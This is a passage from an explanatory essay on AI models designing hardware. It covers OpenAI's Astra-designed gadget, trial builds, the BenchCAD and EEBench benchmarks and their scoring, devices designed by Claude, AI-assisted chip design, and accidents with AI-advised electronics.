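    opening = random error, within 0.2 mm either way
    if |socket + board - opening| > 0.5 mm:
        count a faulty gadget
```

A current model can write this in seconds, but the answer could be anything from 0.9% to 50%, depending on which row of the table it assumes. Measuring real parts can narrow that range. If someone measures 30 assembled boards and finds that the sockets are consistently about 0.15 mm too far to the left, the agent can move the opening left by the same amount. This removes most of that error without asking the factory to be more precise.

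Assembly planning software could catch some of the missing assembly details, including faults like the board that fits in its final position but can't be lowered into the shell. Begg (2026), in *Q&A*, describes AutoAssembler, a product from the Californian company C-Infinity that is meant to turn CAD geometry into a manufacturing plan. The idea is sensible, but the source is an interview about the company's own product, so it isn't evidence of how well the software works.

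OpenAI could also get more data from factories. Its post has a section on working with industry collaborators and another inviting people to help shape AI for engineering and manufacturing. Records of designs that factories rejected, and why, would be especially useful for training.

### What a small batch can't show

Hardware companies usually go through three kinds of trial build before they start selling a device. The names and sizes vary between companies.

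An engineering validation build, often a few dozen units, tests whether the design works at all. Its casings may be 3D-printed or milled, and engineers expect to find faults.

A design validation build uses parts, including moulded casings, made by the processes intended for production. Engineers drop the units, heat them and run them for weeks, then check whether they still meet the requirements. Much of the safety testing and legal approval happens around this stage.

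A production validation build tests the factory. Ordinary line workers make perhaps several hundred units at normal speed, with the final tools and instructions. Engineers count how many pass inspection and look for steps that cause delays.

The accounts don't place OpenAI's small batch in this sequence. It was probably closest to an engineering build, or even earlier. That is an achievement for a week of design work, but a small batch provides little evidence about production.

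One reason is that a batch of ten is too small to reveal faults reliably. If the socket fault affects 0.9% of gadgets, a batch of ten has only about a 9% chance of containing a faulty one, while a production run of 10,000 would contain about 90. Even a fault in a quarter of all units would be absent from about 6% of batches of ten, since 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06.

Prototypes can also differ from production units in ways that hide faults. A 3D-printed shell with upright walls comes out fine. A technician who builds ten gadgets by hand will slide each board until the socket fits and tuck the speaker wire out of the way, perhaps without mentioning either. A line worker with 40 seconds for each gadget may not have time. The components in a small batch may also all come from the same reel or box, so the batch won't show how much they vary between deliveries.

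### How much time fast design saves

Suppose OpenAI's engineers would have needed eight weeks to design the device without Astra, compared with about one week with it, and that building it takes four weeks either way. The total falls from 12 weeks to 5. An eightfold speed-up in design therefore makes the whole project only 2.4 times as fast, and even an instant design would make it only three times as fast.

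The gain usually shrinks when the design needs several builds. Assume that people take two weeks to revise a design after each build and an agent takes a quarter of a week.

| Who designs, and how many builds | Weeks of design | Weeks of building | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three builds | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Agent, three builds | 1.5 | 12 | 13.5 |
| Agent, four builds | 1.75 | 16 | 17.75 |
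| Agent, two builds | 1.25 | 8 | 9.25 |

With three builds each, the agent's project is 1.8 times as fast. If the agent's mistakes force a fourth build, that drops to 1.4 times. If better checks let it skip a build, it rises to 2.6 times. Skipping that build saves 4.25 weeks, nearly three times as long as the agent spends on design in the whole three-build project. Spending an extra three days looking for tolerance problems would therefore save time overall if it avoided even one build.

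OpenAI's experience with a chip is at least consistent with a gain of this size. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that the company developed Jalapeño, a specialised chip it designed with AI's help, in half the typical time. But chips and gadgets are made in very different factories, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

OpenAI's post also gives a more dramatic figure: its hardware teams' use of models, measured in tokens, grew 23-fold between February and October 2026. This is weak evidence of speed because, as Parolari points out, token use doesn't translate directly into productivity. An agent that redraws a bracket 23 times uses far more tokens than one that produces the same bracket correctly the first time.

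### Is the physical world the bottleneck?

Keil expects models to become superhuman hardware engineers soon, "perhaps *very* soon", but thinks these delays will persist even then, because it's hard to "write" a digital design into physical objects accurately and to "read" measurements of those objects back into a computer. Even a model that got every design right at the first attempt would still have a lot of work to do.

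The writing gets harder as a product gets more complicated. Even a gadget made only from off-the-shelf parts depends on someone getting compatible parts to the right place. Keil retells a story from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk about a tiny capacitor that delayed a 2006 test of SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1. The launch site was on a Pacific island, and the only shop with the part in stock was about 6,000 miles away. With custom parts, the result also depends on the machinist's choices. In larger assemblies, the tolerances of individual parts add up, other teams' requirements and schedules have to match, and outside suppliers can bring further problems.

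OpenAI's admission fits this account well, because production limits, tolerances and assembly details all belong to the step from digital files to physical objects. OpenAI also didn't report any faults in the circuit or firmware, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because the company may not have mentioned every fault.

The essay's publisher, the investment firm a16z, also has an interest in the conclusion. It backs manufacturing companies, including Hadrian, whose factory appears in one of the essay's photographs. Such companies look more valuable if physical production is the scarce part of engineering. That is a reason to check the argument against other evidence, though the time calculation leads to much the same conclusion without relying on Keil.

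One benefit of fast design is larger than the argument implies. If a design takes eight weeks, a team will usually build one version and wait to see what's wrong with it, but if it takes a few days, the team can order several versions together. Five shells with slightly different openings and board supports might take the factory little longer than five identical ones, and the team would learn much more from the same four-week wait. Fast design also leaves time for more simulation before the first order. Both could reduce how often the team has to wait for the factory, though neither makes the factory faster.

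Parts of the process of turning a digital design into a physical object are already fairly smooth, too. A board factory works directly from the fabrication files, and machines place most of the components. A rocket has all of Keil's difficulties, but a small gadget with a ready-made radio module and a 3D-printed casing avoids many of them.

Models may also learn to do more of the physical work themselves. The bridge painting that Williams describes suggests Astra can improve physical work over repeated attempts. But a brushstroke can be 2 mm off without spoiling a picture, while the USB socket has only 0.5 mm to spare. Painting another picture also takes far less time than getting another batch of casings from a factory.

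## How well do models score on engineering tests?

A trial build shows what is wrong with a design, but it takes weeks and is expensive. Benchmarks are much cheaper because software marks the answers. Three cover the kind of work Astra did on OpenAI's device: BenchCAD for mechanical parts and circuit connections, EEBench for electrical engineering, and PCB Gym for laying out circuit boards.

### Rebuilding a part from pictures

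Researchers at three American universities released the first version of the BenchCAD test in May 2026, and the open research initiative behind it, also called BenchCAD, maintains the later versions. Version 1 has 17,900 mechanical parts in 106 families, such as gears, springs and brackets. In the main task, the model receives pictures of a part from four standard directions and must write a CadQuery program that recreates the part.

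The grading software runs the program and scores its overlap with the original part, measuring volume in small cubes. Suppose the part is a flat plate, 40 cubes long, 20 wide and one thick, with four screw holes that each remove four cubes. The real plate fills 800 − 16 = 784 cubes. A model that forgets all four holes fills 800, so it scores

784 / 800 = 0.98

As with the shell's missing USB opening, an error that makes the part useless costs very little, here 0.02.

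In another task, the model receives a CadQuery program and an instruction to change it. Plain overlap would be a bad score here, because the original part usually looks a lot like the target and a model could do well by changing nothing. *BenchCAD* therefore measures how much of the remaining gap the model closes:

(overlap after the edit − overlap before) / (1 − overlap before)

A model that does nothing scores zero. If widening a hole raises the overlap from 0.95 to 0.99, the score is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8.

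In the last two tasks, the model answers numerical questions about a part from either pictures or code. In the May results, the best model scored 0.587 from pictures and about 0.838 from code. Blank pictures still produced a score of 0.375, so a score of 0.5 on the picture questions is only 0.125 higher than a score obtained without seeing the part.

Models have since become very good at the main task, especially when they can check their work. *CADMAGEDDON* (Pavlov, Gavrilov and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from the public leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.747 from the pictures alone, and 0.963 when it could also run Python to render, measure and revise the part. Astra scored 0.959 with similar tools.

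Some of that success could come from training on BenchCAD's 17,900 parts, which are all public. BenchCAD reports that a small model trained on every family of parts reached an overlap of 0.76 on ten of the families, while a similar model trained without those ten reached only 0.46 on them. It's unclear whether any of the leading models trained on BenchCAD's parts.

### How version 2 scores a part

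Version 2.0 lets models use tools and revise their work, and tests them on more than single parts. 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's post, says the tasks include rebuilding mechanical parts and identifying circuit connections.

For the part-rebuilding task, Pavlov and colleagues give the formula:

part score = 0.8 × overlap term + 0.2 × topology term

The topology term compares the number of separate bodies, through-holes and enclosed cavities. For a rough estimate, we can ignore the overlap term's correction for chance agreement. The plate without holes now scores 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784, plus any topology credit for having the right number of bodies and cavities. Leaving out the holes can therefore lower the score by up to about 0.22, roughly ten times as much as before.

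The formula still doesn't penalize errors in overall size. Before comparing two shapes, the software scales each to its own bounding box, the smallest box that holds it, so a plate that is 10% too large in every direction would lose no points. That's reasonable if the pictures don't give dimensions, but a casing 10% too large won't fit its lid.

Small errors also barely affect the score. The grid is 128 cubes along each side, so if the voice gadget's 65 mm shell spans it, each cube is about 0.5 mm wide, the same as the entire clearance on one side of the USB socket.

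OpenAI's post about the device, which Astra designed, also included a section on measuring progress. According to 凤凰网, Astra averaged 0.594 on BenchCAD 2.0 at its highest reasoning setting, while a "newer internal model" averaged 0.875. The newer model's score was 47% higher, and its shortfall from a perfect score was about two-thirds smaller. The scores fed speculation that OpenAI was about to release GPT-6.2 Astra, whose name had started to appear in some users' Codex statistics, but the company hadn't identified the newer model.

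An average score such as 0.594 doesn't measure the share of answers that were usable. Pavlov and colleagues also counted how many parts reached 0.9. They ran Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, on 23 public parts from version 2.0, giving it an exact 3D mesh of each part instead of pictures. In an ordinary coding agent, it averaged 0.790. Seventeen parts reached 0.9, so the other six must have averaged less than 0.5, and the model returned nothing for two of those. An engineer would much rather have this result than 23 parts that each score 0.79, because the 17 high-scoring parts may need little work.

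Astra's 58% in the MUSE benchmark, by contrast, was a share of fully correct designs.

### Which BenchCAD scores can be compared?

Stevenson (2026), in *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future*, describes version 2.1, which has 100 cases in six tasks. They include rebuilding parts and assemblies from engineering drawings or rendered views, and wiring circuit boards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.835 in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and 0.754 in BenchCAD's standard harness. (A harness is the software that runs a model, gives it tools and returns the results.)

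| Model | Version 1 | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1, standard harness | Version 2.1, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.959 | 0.594 | – | – |
| OpenAI's newer internal model | – | 0.875 | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.843, on a modified test | – | – | 0.444 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 0.754 | 0.835 |

Scores are comparable only within a column. Astra, for example, fell from 0.959 to 0.594 when the test got harder. Stevenson reports that BenchCAD warns against comparing scores from 2.0 with scores from 2.1, or scores from different harnesses. So OpenAI's 0.875 and Anthropic's 0.835 don't show which company has the better model for mechanical design.

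The first column comes from the comparison table on OpenAI's launch page for Astra, but according to a footnote there, the Claude scores reflect three modifications to the test.

The last column gives the cleanest comparison because both models ran on the same version of the test in the same harness, Claude Code. Fable 5.2 nearly doubled its predecessor's score. Stevenson credits better geometric reasoning and the ability to inspect a design, discard it and try again. Both models had the same tools, so access to them can't explain the improvement by itself, and the newer model must have used them better or needed them less.

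The harness can still make a large difference. Pavlov and colleagues built one that measures the mesh and names its holes, edges and levels, so the model can pick a hole by name instead of working out coordinates. Qwen's average on the 23 parts rose from 0.790 to 0.933. Some of that gain may be luck, because they kept the best of up to five attempts per part with their own harness and the best of two with the ordinary one. The higher score also doesn't show that Qwen is a better designer than Astra, which scored 0.58 on this task from pictures, without the exact measurements in a mesh. Even with the specialised harness, some parts were missing 0.7 mm walls, and a part with 51 through-holes was built with at most two.

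Small gaps within a column may also be due to chance. On the part task of version 2.0, which has only 28 private cases, Astra scored 0.58, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each scored 0.59. If scores on individual parts have a standard deviation of 0.35, which is a guess, the margin of error on each average is about 0.13. The gap between Astra and OpenAI's internal model is too large to explain this way.

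The reliability of a score also depends on who ran the test. BenchCAD's project page says its team regrades every leaderboard entry from the model's raw answers and never accepts a company's own figure. But Pavlov and colleagues mark several version 1 entries, including Astra's, as reported by the companies themselves. Those scores may well be right, but the private cases in version 2.0 are a better safeguard because nobody outside the project can practise on them.

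### What a good BenchCAD score leaves out

In the rebuilding tasks, the model has to work out the shape of a part somebody else designed and copy it. Astra had to decide what shape OpenAI's device should be, and had no correct answer to compare its design with.

BenchCAD lists other gaps in version 1. Experts wrote the part families, so the test doesn't capture the variety of real company designs, with their manufacturing tolerances, assembly information and unwritten intentions. About half the families take their dimensions from published engineering standards, but the test doesn't check that each part meets all the tolerances and material rules in those standards.

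*CADEngBench* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a part would work. The model has to create and edit each of 300 parts, about half of them from BenchCAD. It receives a brief, pictures and a list of requirements. Hidden checks test for features the design must keep, which would catch the plate without screw holes. For 164 of the parts, the software also runs a finite element analysis, which divides the part into small pieces and calculates how it bends and where it might break under load.

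A separate set of 150 pairs of parts tests whether a model can work out how two parts join, for example with a hinge, a slider or a ball joint. That is closer to designing a casing with a lid, but the tests are all simulated and don't cover physical problems with glue or a badly placed wire.

### Two tests of electronics

EEBench, run by the developers of atopile, tests agents on electrical engineering work. Posch points out that laying out a board from a finished schematic is only one step of that work. Scoring is hard because two good engineers can design different circuits for the same job. The atopile developers say most engineers judge a design by intuition and long experience, and say they have tried to turn that judgement into fixed rules.

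They built the test while choosing a model for their own agent, so they have a good reason to want accurate results. But a model that does well with their code-based system might do worse in KiCad, and vice versa.

Astra's 69.3% has a margin of plus or minus 10 points. Claude Opus 5 was in roughly the same range, though Astra was cheaper and faster. With that margin, Astra's score on a much larger set of similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 79%. If the Opus score is equally uncertain, the margin on the difference between them is

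√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points

A smaller gap could easily come from which tasks happened to be in the test, so the two scores can't establish a ranking.

A 10-point margin suggests a small test. If every task is pass or fail and the margin is a standard 95% margin, the test has about 80 tasks. Cutting the margin to 2 points would require about 2,000 tasks.

Comparing the models task by task can help, since some tasks are hard for every model. Suppose both models try the same 80 tasks and get the same result on 68. Of the other 12, Astra passes eight and Opus passes four. Astra is then 5 percentage points ahead, but tossing a coin for each of the 12 would give a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time, so the lead would be too small to show which model is better.

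PCB Gym, Anthropic's internal test, is narrower. Fable 5 scored 25% on it and Fable 5.2 scored 69%, which is good evidence of progress at laying out boards. These scores don't show whether Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, because outsiders can't run Astra on an internal test. The 69% also isn't comparable to Astra's 69.3% on EEBench, which covers different work.

The meaning of a routing score also depends heavily on how the test awards partial credit. A score of 69% could mean that a model finished 69 boards out of 100, or that it left about a third of the tracks off every board. A model with the first result would be very useful, but one with the second wouldn't have produced a single working board.

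*EDA Bench* showed through simulations that even a fully routed board may not work as intended. Neither a placement and routing score nor a BenchCAD score would reveal that kind of failure.

### From task scores to a working device

Suppose a model does well on everything and gets each kind of task right 90% of the time. A gadget that takes ten such steps, with independent errors and no checking, would work

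0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time.

An agent that checks its work can do much better. Assume that it notices some share of its errors and gets one more try at each of those steps, again with a 90% chance of success. If it notices half of them, each step ends up right with probability

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945

and all ten are right 57% of the time.

| Share of errors the agent notices | Each step ends up right | All ten steps are right |
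|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| Half | 94.5% | 57% |
| Four in five | 97.2% | 75% |
| All | 99% | 90% |

For comparison, a model that never checks its work but makes half as many errors would get all ten steps right 60% of the time. So noticing half the errors helps nearly as much as making half as many. A single-attempt test doesn't measure how well a model finds its own mistakes, which is one reason to prefer benchmarks that let models use tools.

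The assumption that errors are independent matters just as much. If 100 devices have ten steps each, 90% accuracy means that 100 of the 1,000 steps go wrong. If every device gets one error, none of them works, but if all the errors fall in the same ten devices, the other 90 work. A model that scores 90% on every step could therefore have a success rate anywhere from 0 to 90%.

Real errors probably cluster to some extent, which would make 35% too pessimistic. An agent that misreads the battery's size may get the cradle, the board outline and the lid wrong together, and a simple device may have no errors at all.

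However, the sum leaves out errors between the steps, such as the voice gadget's pin swap. A model could score 100% on separate tests of boards and firmware and still make that mistake.

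## What other hardware have AI models designed?

Until recently, few AI designs became complete devices. In 2024 the electronics site Hackaday looked at how language models handled circuit board design, starting with the schematic. Posch recalls that it concluded "you might as well just do it all by hand".

Anthropic's models were still poor at this work a little over a year before November 2026. *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 built 3 devices on Higgs Field* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that the models placed supporting parts too far from their chips and sometimes turned connectors the wrong way. The article is a careless paraphrase of Anthropic's post (the "Higgs Field" in the headline has nothing to do with the devices), but its main points match EconoTimes' account and Anthropic's summary.

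A supporting part in the wrong place can stop a correct circuit from working. For example, the track between a chip and the capacitor that steadies its supply opposes sudden changes in current. Engineers call this inductance, and each millimetre of track adds roughly 1 nanohenry of it. Suppose the chip's current jumps by 0.1 A in 5 nanoseconds. If the capacitor is 20 mm away, the voltage at the chip briefly drops by

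20 nH × 0.1 A / 5 ns = 0.4 V

which could make a 3.3 V chip misbehave. At 2 mm the drop is only 0.04 V. The connections are identical in both layouts, so the electrical rule check passes either way. A USB socket that faces the middle of the board passes too, although nobody can plug a cable into it.

### Anthropic's three devices

Six days after OpenAI described its gadget, Anthropic's *Testing Claude on real-world electronics design* (2026) reported a similar test. Anthropic asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and Diode Computers built all three.

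According to Rhodes, Anthropic asked Claude to design a speakerphone, a puck that plugs into a computer over USB-C and has microphones, a speaker, Bluetooth and an antenna made from the circuit board's copper. Claude responded with a specification, schematics, a board layout, a 3D-printable casing, firmware and a parts list.

The short request already included one engineering decision, that the antenna would be printed on the circuit board. Bluetooth uses radio waves at about 2.4 GHz, which are about 125 mm long, and a simple antenna is a quarter of that, or 31 mm. The board material shortens it somewhat, but it still takes up a good part of the edge of a palm-sized puck and needs to be kept away from other copper. If the request had been only for "a speakerphone", Claude would have had to choose between a printed antenna and a separate one. A ready-made radio module with a printed antenna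 would also satisfy the prompt and make the job much easier. It's unclear whether Claude used one or designed the antenna itself.

A speakerphone is also a fairly demanding device because it has to listen while it is making noise. Suppose its speaker is 50 mm from the microphone and the person talking is 1 metre away. Sound pressure falls in proportion to distance, so if both are equally loud at the same distance, the speaker's sound is 1,000 / 50 = 20 times as strong at the microphone. Something has to subtract it, or the person at the other end will hear an echo. (The calling program on the computer can often do this, so Claude's firmware may not have had to.)

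Diode's engineers assembled the prototypes and ran the firmware under Claude's direction. They design and manufacture circuit boards for a living, so they would probably have noticed a chip that was the wrong way round even if Claude's instructions didn't mention it. Diode had also helped to train earlier Claude models on electronics, so it wasn't an independent judge.

All three prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry, which is a very good result because circuitry is usually the slowest and most expensive part to correct. Claude may still have rewritten the firmware or redrawn a casing several times, so this doesn't mean that everything worked the first time.

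Three successes also leave a lot of room for luck. A model that gets half its circuits right would get three in a row one time in eight. If its success rate were 37%, three in a row would still happen about 5% of the time:

0.37³ ≈ 0.05

The result is good evidence against a very low success rate, but it can't distinguish a 70% success rate from a 95% one. The calculation is also valid only if Anthropic tried just these three devices.

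The speakerphone has worked for several weeks. Anthropic doesn't know how the devices will hold up over a longer period or whether they would pass the certification commercial products need.

### A synthesizer for $200

Three weeks later, Svensson (2026), who has no stated connection to Anthropic, published *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*. It describes Svensson's homemade module for Eurorack, a standard format for synthesizers that musicians assemble from separate units. Svensson had wanted to replace a module that imitates a piano, but the commercial alternative was always out of stock.

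The published prompt asks for a "wavetable polysynth", which is an instrument that can play several notes at once by reading a stored wave at different speeds. Suppose one cycle of the wave takes up 2,048 numbers in memory, and the module sends out 48,000 numbers a second. To play an A at 440 cycles a second, the software has to move forward by

440 × 2,048 / 48,000 ≈ 18.8

places in the table each time it sends out a number. Svensson wanted every note to use the same wave, so one table is enough.

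Svensson also asked for a filter, an envelope (which shapes how a note's loudness rises and falls), a display of the wave, and perhaps a reverb. Notes would arrive through a 3.5 mm socket for MIDI, the standard digital language for musical instruments. Svensson wanted parts that were available to buy, and asked Claude to assess whether everything could fit in a width of 12 HP (about 61 mm).

Claude worked for about thirty minutes, with "a bit of back and forth", including the time it took to write the software and make pictures of the design. Svensson's earlier, simpler boards had each taken him several evenings, partly because the design software was hard to figure out.

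Claude also found the components, which Svensson had to order from four suppliers. When the parts arrived, Svensson measured them and found details that weren't in the documentation, which meant a small revision to the board. Svensson hadn't yet bought any boards, so only a file had to change. The boards took about a week to arrive, and a mistake found after that would have meant another week's wait and another minimum order of five.

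Claude wrote a step-by-step assembly guide, and Svensson soldered the parts by hand. The only mishap was a blown resistor, caused by a multimeter on the wrong setting. The module worked when first powered up, though Svensson had set aside a whole weekend for fixing problems.

The project cost about $200 and took at most 20 days, the time between Anthropic's report and Svensson's post. If it took the full 20 days, Claude's half-hour was about a thousandth of the total, and most of the rest went on shipping, soldering and things unrelated to the project.

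Svensson acknowledges that the electronics were easy. Most of the work happens on a Daisy Seed3, a ready-made board that Claude's circuit powers and connects to the controls and audio sockets. Posch had already conceded that an AI-designed board "can be a nice shortcut" for this kind of one-off project.

Svensson calls the finished module's ergonomics "terrible" and guesses that the knobs are so crowded because Claude doesn't have fingers. The width requested in the prompt may also be partly to blame. Three columns of knobs across 61 mm would be about 20 mm apart, so 14 mm knobs would have only 6 mm between them, much less than the width of a finger. Claude could have warned that this width was too small for comfort, as an experienced instrument designer probably would have. The crowding would ruin a module for live performance, but it doesn't matter much here because Svensson plans to set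 the sound once and leave it.

Svensson wonders how Claude would manage with analogue modules, which make sound with circuits alone. They would be a harder test, because the values of real components affect the pitch directly. In a simple oscillator, the frequency is inversely proportional to a resistance times a capacitance. If the resistor is 1% too large and the capacitor 5% too large, their product is about 6% too large and the note is about a semitone flat. An analogue designer therefore has to add a way to tune the circuit, whereas a digital module needs only a correct number in its software.

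### Builds that went less well

Keil had three models, Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6, help build an interactive desk lamp, and made the task into a benchmark called LuxoBench. Others tried to get Astra to design a DJ controller, or had the leading models design bridges and then 3D-printed them. Keil concluded from these experiments that the models weren't quite ready to work on their own.

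That verdict dates from 20 October, before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so it could already be too harsh. But the lamp test included Astra, and OpenAI published its device two weeks later. The two results are compatible because Keil was judging whether models could do engineering-grade work without help, whereas OpenAI had two people running the model and its device still wasn't ready for production.

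Failures are probably more common than the published cases suggest. Suppose 20 hobbyists each have a model design a gadget, and half of the gadgets work. If eight of the ten successful builders write about it but only two of the unsuccessful ones do, eight of the ten posts will describe successes, which makes the success rate look like 80% when it is really 50%.

Many failed designs are also never built. When atomic14 opened Claude's board in KiCad, the parts had no connections between them, a mistake so obvious that nobody would have paid a factory to make the board. People who give up at that point have no broken device to show. A fair estimate would need someone to announce a list of devices in advance and report on every one.

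### How the builds compare

| | OpenAI's device | Anthropic's three devices | Svensson's synthesizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Prompt | Not reported | Short request; main points of the speakerphone's known | Published |
| Parts designed | Appearance, casing, PCB, interface, firmware, link to Codex | Schematics, PCBs and firmware; a printable casing for the speakerphone | Circuit, PCB and software |
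| Human intervention | Two people ran Astra, apparently without direct edits | Engineers assembled the devices and ran the firmware as Claude directed | Some discussion with Claude, then measuring, ordering and soldering |
| Builder | A contract manufacturer | Diode Computers | Svensson, with factory-made boards |
| Revisions | Several more rounds needed before production | No circuit fixes to the prototypes | One small board revision before ordering |
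| Published files | None reported | None reported | All code and design files |
| Result | A small batch of prototypes, with no test results | Three working prototypes, one in use for weeks | One working module, awkward to play |

The table doesn't show which model designs hardware better, because the devices differ too much in difficulty and nobody has published OpenAI's prompts. Anthropic has the strongest evidence of working circuits. Svensson's project is the easiest to check, since anyone can download the files, but it is also the least ambitious.

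OpenAI's project is the only one in which the company has admitted trouble with tolerances, assembly and the manufacturer's limits, and the only one that went to a contract manufacturer with production in mind. A skilled engineer with a 3D-printed casing can work around a tight fit or a missing instruction, and a hobbyist needs only one working unit. Claude's designs may well have similar faults that nobody has had reason to look for. Rhodes writes that Claude did anticipate manufacturing constraints, but a handful of prototypes is only a weak test of this.

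### How OpenAI's engineers use the models

Most professional use involves smaller tasks than designing a whole gadget. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's hardware and infrastructure teams use Codex and ChatGPT to create and modify CAD models, produce manufacturing drawings, set up simulations and review designs. The work includes robots and the equipment that runs the company's models. An engineer can check each drawing from a job of this size before using it, so a model can be useful well before it is reliable enough to design a whole device.

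The hardware team's token use has increased 23-fold since February, equivalent to doubling every two months. This shows that the team uses the models much more, but it doesn't measure how much more work gets done.

One reason is that an agent's model rereads its growing prompt at every tool call. Suppose each call adds 1,000 tokens. A job with ten calls then reads

1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens

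while a job with fifty calls reads 1,275,000, or 23 times as many. If OpenAI counts every token that its models read, the whole increase could come from engineers giving the agent the same number of jobs as before, each with five times as many steps. Those longer jobs may be much more valuable, or the agent may be spending the extra steps fixing its own mistakes.

The growth in token use also depends on the starting point. If one engineer on the team used the models in February and 23 do now, token use would rise 23-fold even if none of them used more than the first did. The number of drawings that passed review, or the hours engineers spent on each, would measure the benefit much better.

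RaceXpress' *OpenAI breidt samenwerking met Ganassi uit tot een seizoenslange sponsoring van Palou* describes OpenAI's partnership with Chip Ganassi Racing, an American motor-racing team, as a sponsorship deal that makes OpenAI the main sponsor of Alex Palou's IndyCar for a full season. The deal isn't evidence that OpenAI's models design any of the car's parts, although a racing team would be a sensible customer for AI-assisted engineering because it makes small numbers of parts and often wants a new version before the next race.

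### Smaller circuits on a chip

The best-documented professional results are in chip design. On 18 November 2026, about two weeks after its post on the gadget, OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which covers Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI models, and work with the chip company AMD. According to Roach, other companies had already asked OpenAI by the end of September how it had developed Jalapeño so quickly.

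Chip design suits language models because much of it is text. Engineers use a language such as SystemVerilog to describe what data a chip stores and what it does with that data at each tick of its clock. Synthesis software then turns the description into standard cells, small ready-made circuits of known size. Two descriptions of the same calculation can need very different numbers of cells.

OpenAI started using its models on Jalapeño in early 2025, beginning with GPT-4o, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026). The models reworked the circuits that add, multiply and convert numbers. OpenAI estimates that these changes shrank the standard-cell area of the chip's vector unit, which works on lists of numbers, by about 13%, and that of its matrix unit, which works on grids, by about 10%. The company says it confirmed the improvements while testing the finished silicon.

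One redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller and produced its answer in one clock cycle instead of two. The time saved depends on the calculation. If each of 1,000 multiplications uses the previous answer, the total falls from 2,000 cycles to 1,000. But if the multiplications are independent, a typical two-cycle multiplier can start a new one every cycle, so the total falls only from 1,001 to 1,000. The smaller area helps in both cases, because it leaves room for more multipliers or allows a smaller, cheaper chip.

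The AMD work is arguably more impressive, since AMD's engineers had already optimised the designs heavily. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's models rewrote the code for important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI says the models made about a year's normal progress in less than five months. AMD has used some of the changes in chips it recently sent for manufacture and added others to its files for future versions. It has also confirmed single-digit improvements in parts of its next flagship CPU.

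"Up to 14%" is the best result, so the typical block presumably improved by less. The percentages also apply to parts of a chip. If Jalapeño's vector unit took up 10% of the chip and its matrix unit 30%, which are invented figures, the savings would come to

0.10 × 13% + 0.30 × 10% = 4.3%

of the whole chip.

The models could compare each new version with a circuit that already worked, a big advantage that Astra lacked when it designed the gadget. They used software from Synopsys, a maker of chip-design tools, to check that a change kept the circuit's function and to measure its effect on power, speed and area. Verification software can often prove mathematically that two circuits always give the same answer, which is useful because trying every input would usually take too long. A multiplier for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing a billion a second would take about 585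 years. With verification software, an agent can try thousands of rearrangements, throw away any that change the result and keep the smallest.

OpenAI and Synopsys now plan to train a model called GPT-Synopsys to use such tools as a professional chip engineer does.

OpenAI also tested its models on two free processor designs, PicoRV32 and Ibex, in 9,881 scored runs. In one task, a model had to make an existing processor do more work per second. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model that designed the gadget, had the highest average score on both processors at about 112,000 tokens per run. On PicoRV32, its score was about twice GPT-6 Astra's.

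In the other task, the models had to design a processor from a written specification. All five models scored higher on this than on improving the existing design, with GPT-6.2 Astra averaging more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. The comparison may be misleading because, as OpenAI notes, a model designing from the specification could leave out features of the original, such as some extra instructions or the counters that record how a program is running. This can make a processor faster without making it a better product. OpenAI says that future tests need stricter requirements, limits on area, and timing checks on the physical layout.

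## What could go wrong with an AI-designed device, and who checks it?

More is at stake in OpenAI's work with other companies than in the gadget, which is a side project. OpenAI's post about the gadget has a section headed "Safely deploying with industry collaborators", and IT之家 describes two such collaborations. Aerodynamics and crash-safety engineers at the Japanese carmaker Mazda are using OpenAI's models, along with airflow and structural simulations, to explore new car designs. Chip Ganassi Racing, the team OpenAI sponsors, is testing whether the models can turn 3D scans of parts into editable CAD models and manufacturing drawings when the original files are missing.

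Neither IT之家 nor 凤凰网 reports which risks OpenAI sees in this work, what safeguards it has, who gets access or what the engineers must review. Those details matter because both projects could produce a design that looks right but isn't safe. For example, a scan of a worn suspension bracket records the wear as part of the shape and can't show which alloy the original maker used, so a replacement that matches the scan exactly could still snap.

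Simulations can mislead too, especially when a model tries many designs and keeps the one that scores best. If 100 designs are equally safe and the simulation's random error has a standard deviation of 2%, the top scorer will appear about 5% safer than it is. Carmakers crash real cars before selling a new model, which should expose large errors. A small company with an AI-designed gadget may have no comparable test.

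### Accidents

Samuel Beek blew every fuse in his house with an electric door opener he had built on ChatGPT's advice. According to WIRED's report *They Built the ‘Cursor for Hardware.’ Now, Anthropic Wants In*, the chatbot had mixed up wet and dry connections. A dry contact is a bare switch, while a wet one supplies power. Connecting a wet contact to terminals meant for a dry one sends current into a circuit that may not be able to handle it.

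Beek later founded Schematik, an AI assistant that suggests parts for a device and guides the user through assembly. It currently helps only with devices that run at three or five volts, which rules out mains wiring, the kind that causes many household shocks.

Low voltage doesn't rule out fire, though. The voice gadget's 1,000 milliamp-hour cell stores about 3.7 watt-hours. If a fault joins its terminals through a total resistance of 0.1 ohms, the current is

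3.7 V / 0.1 Ω = 37 A

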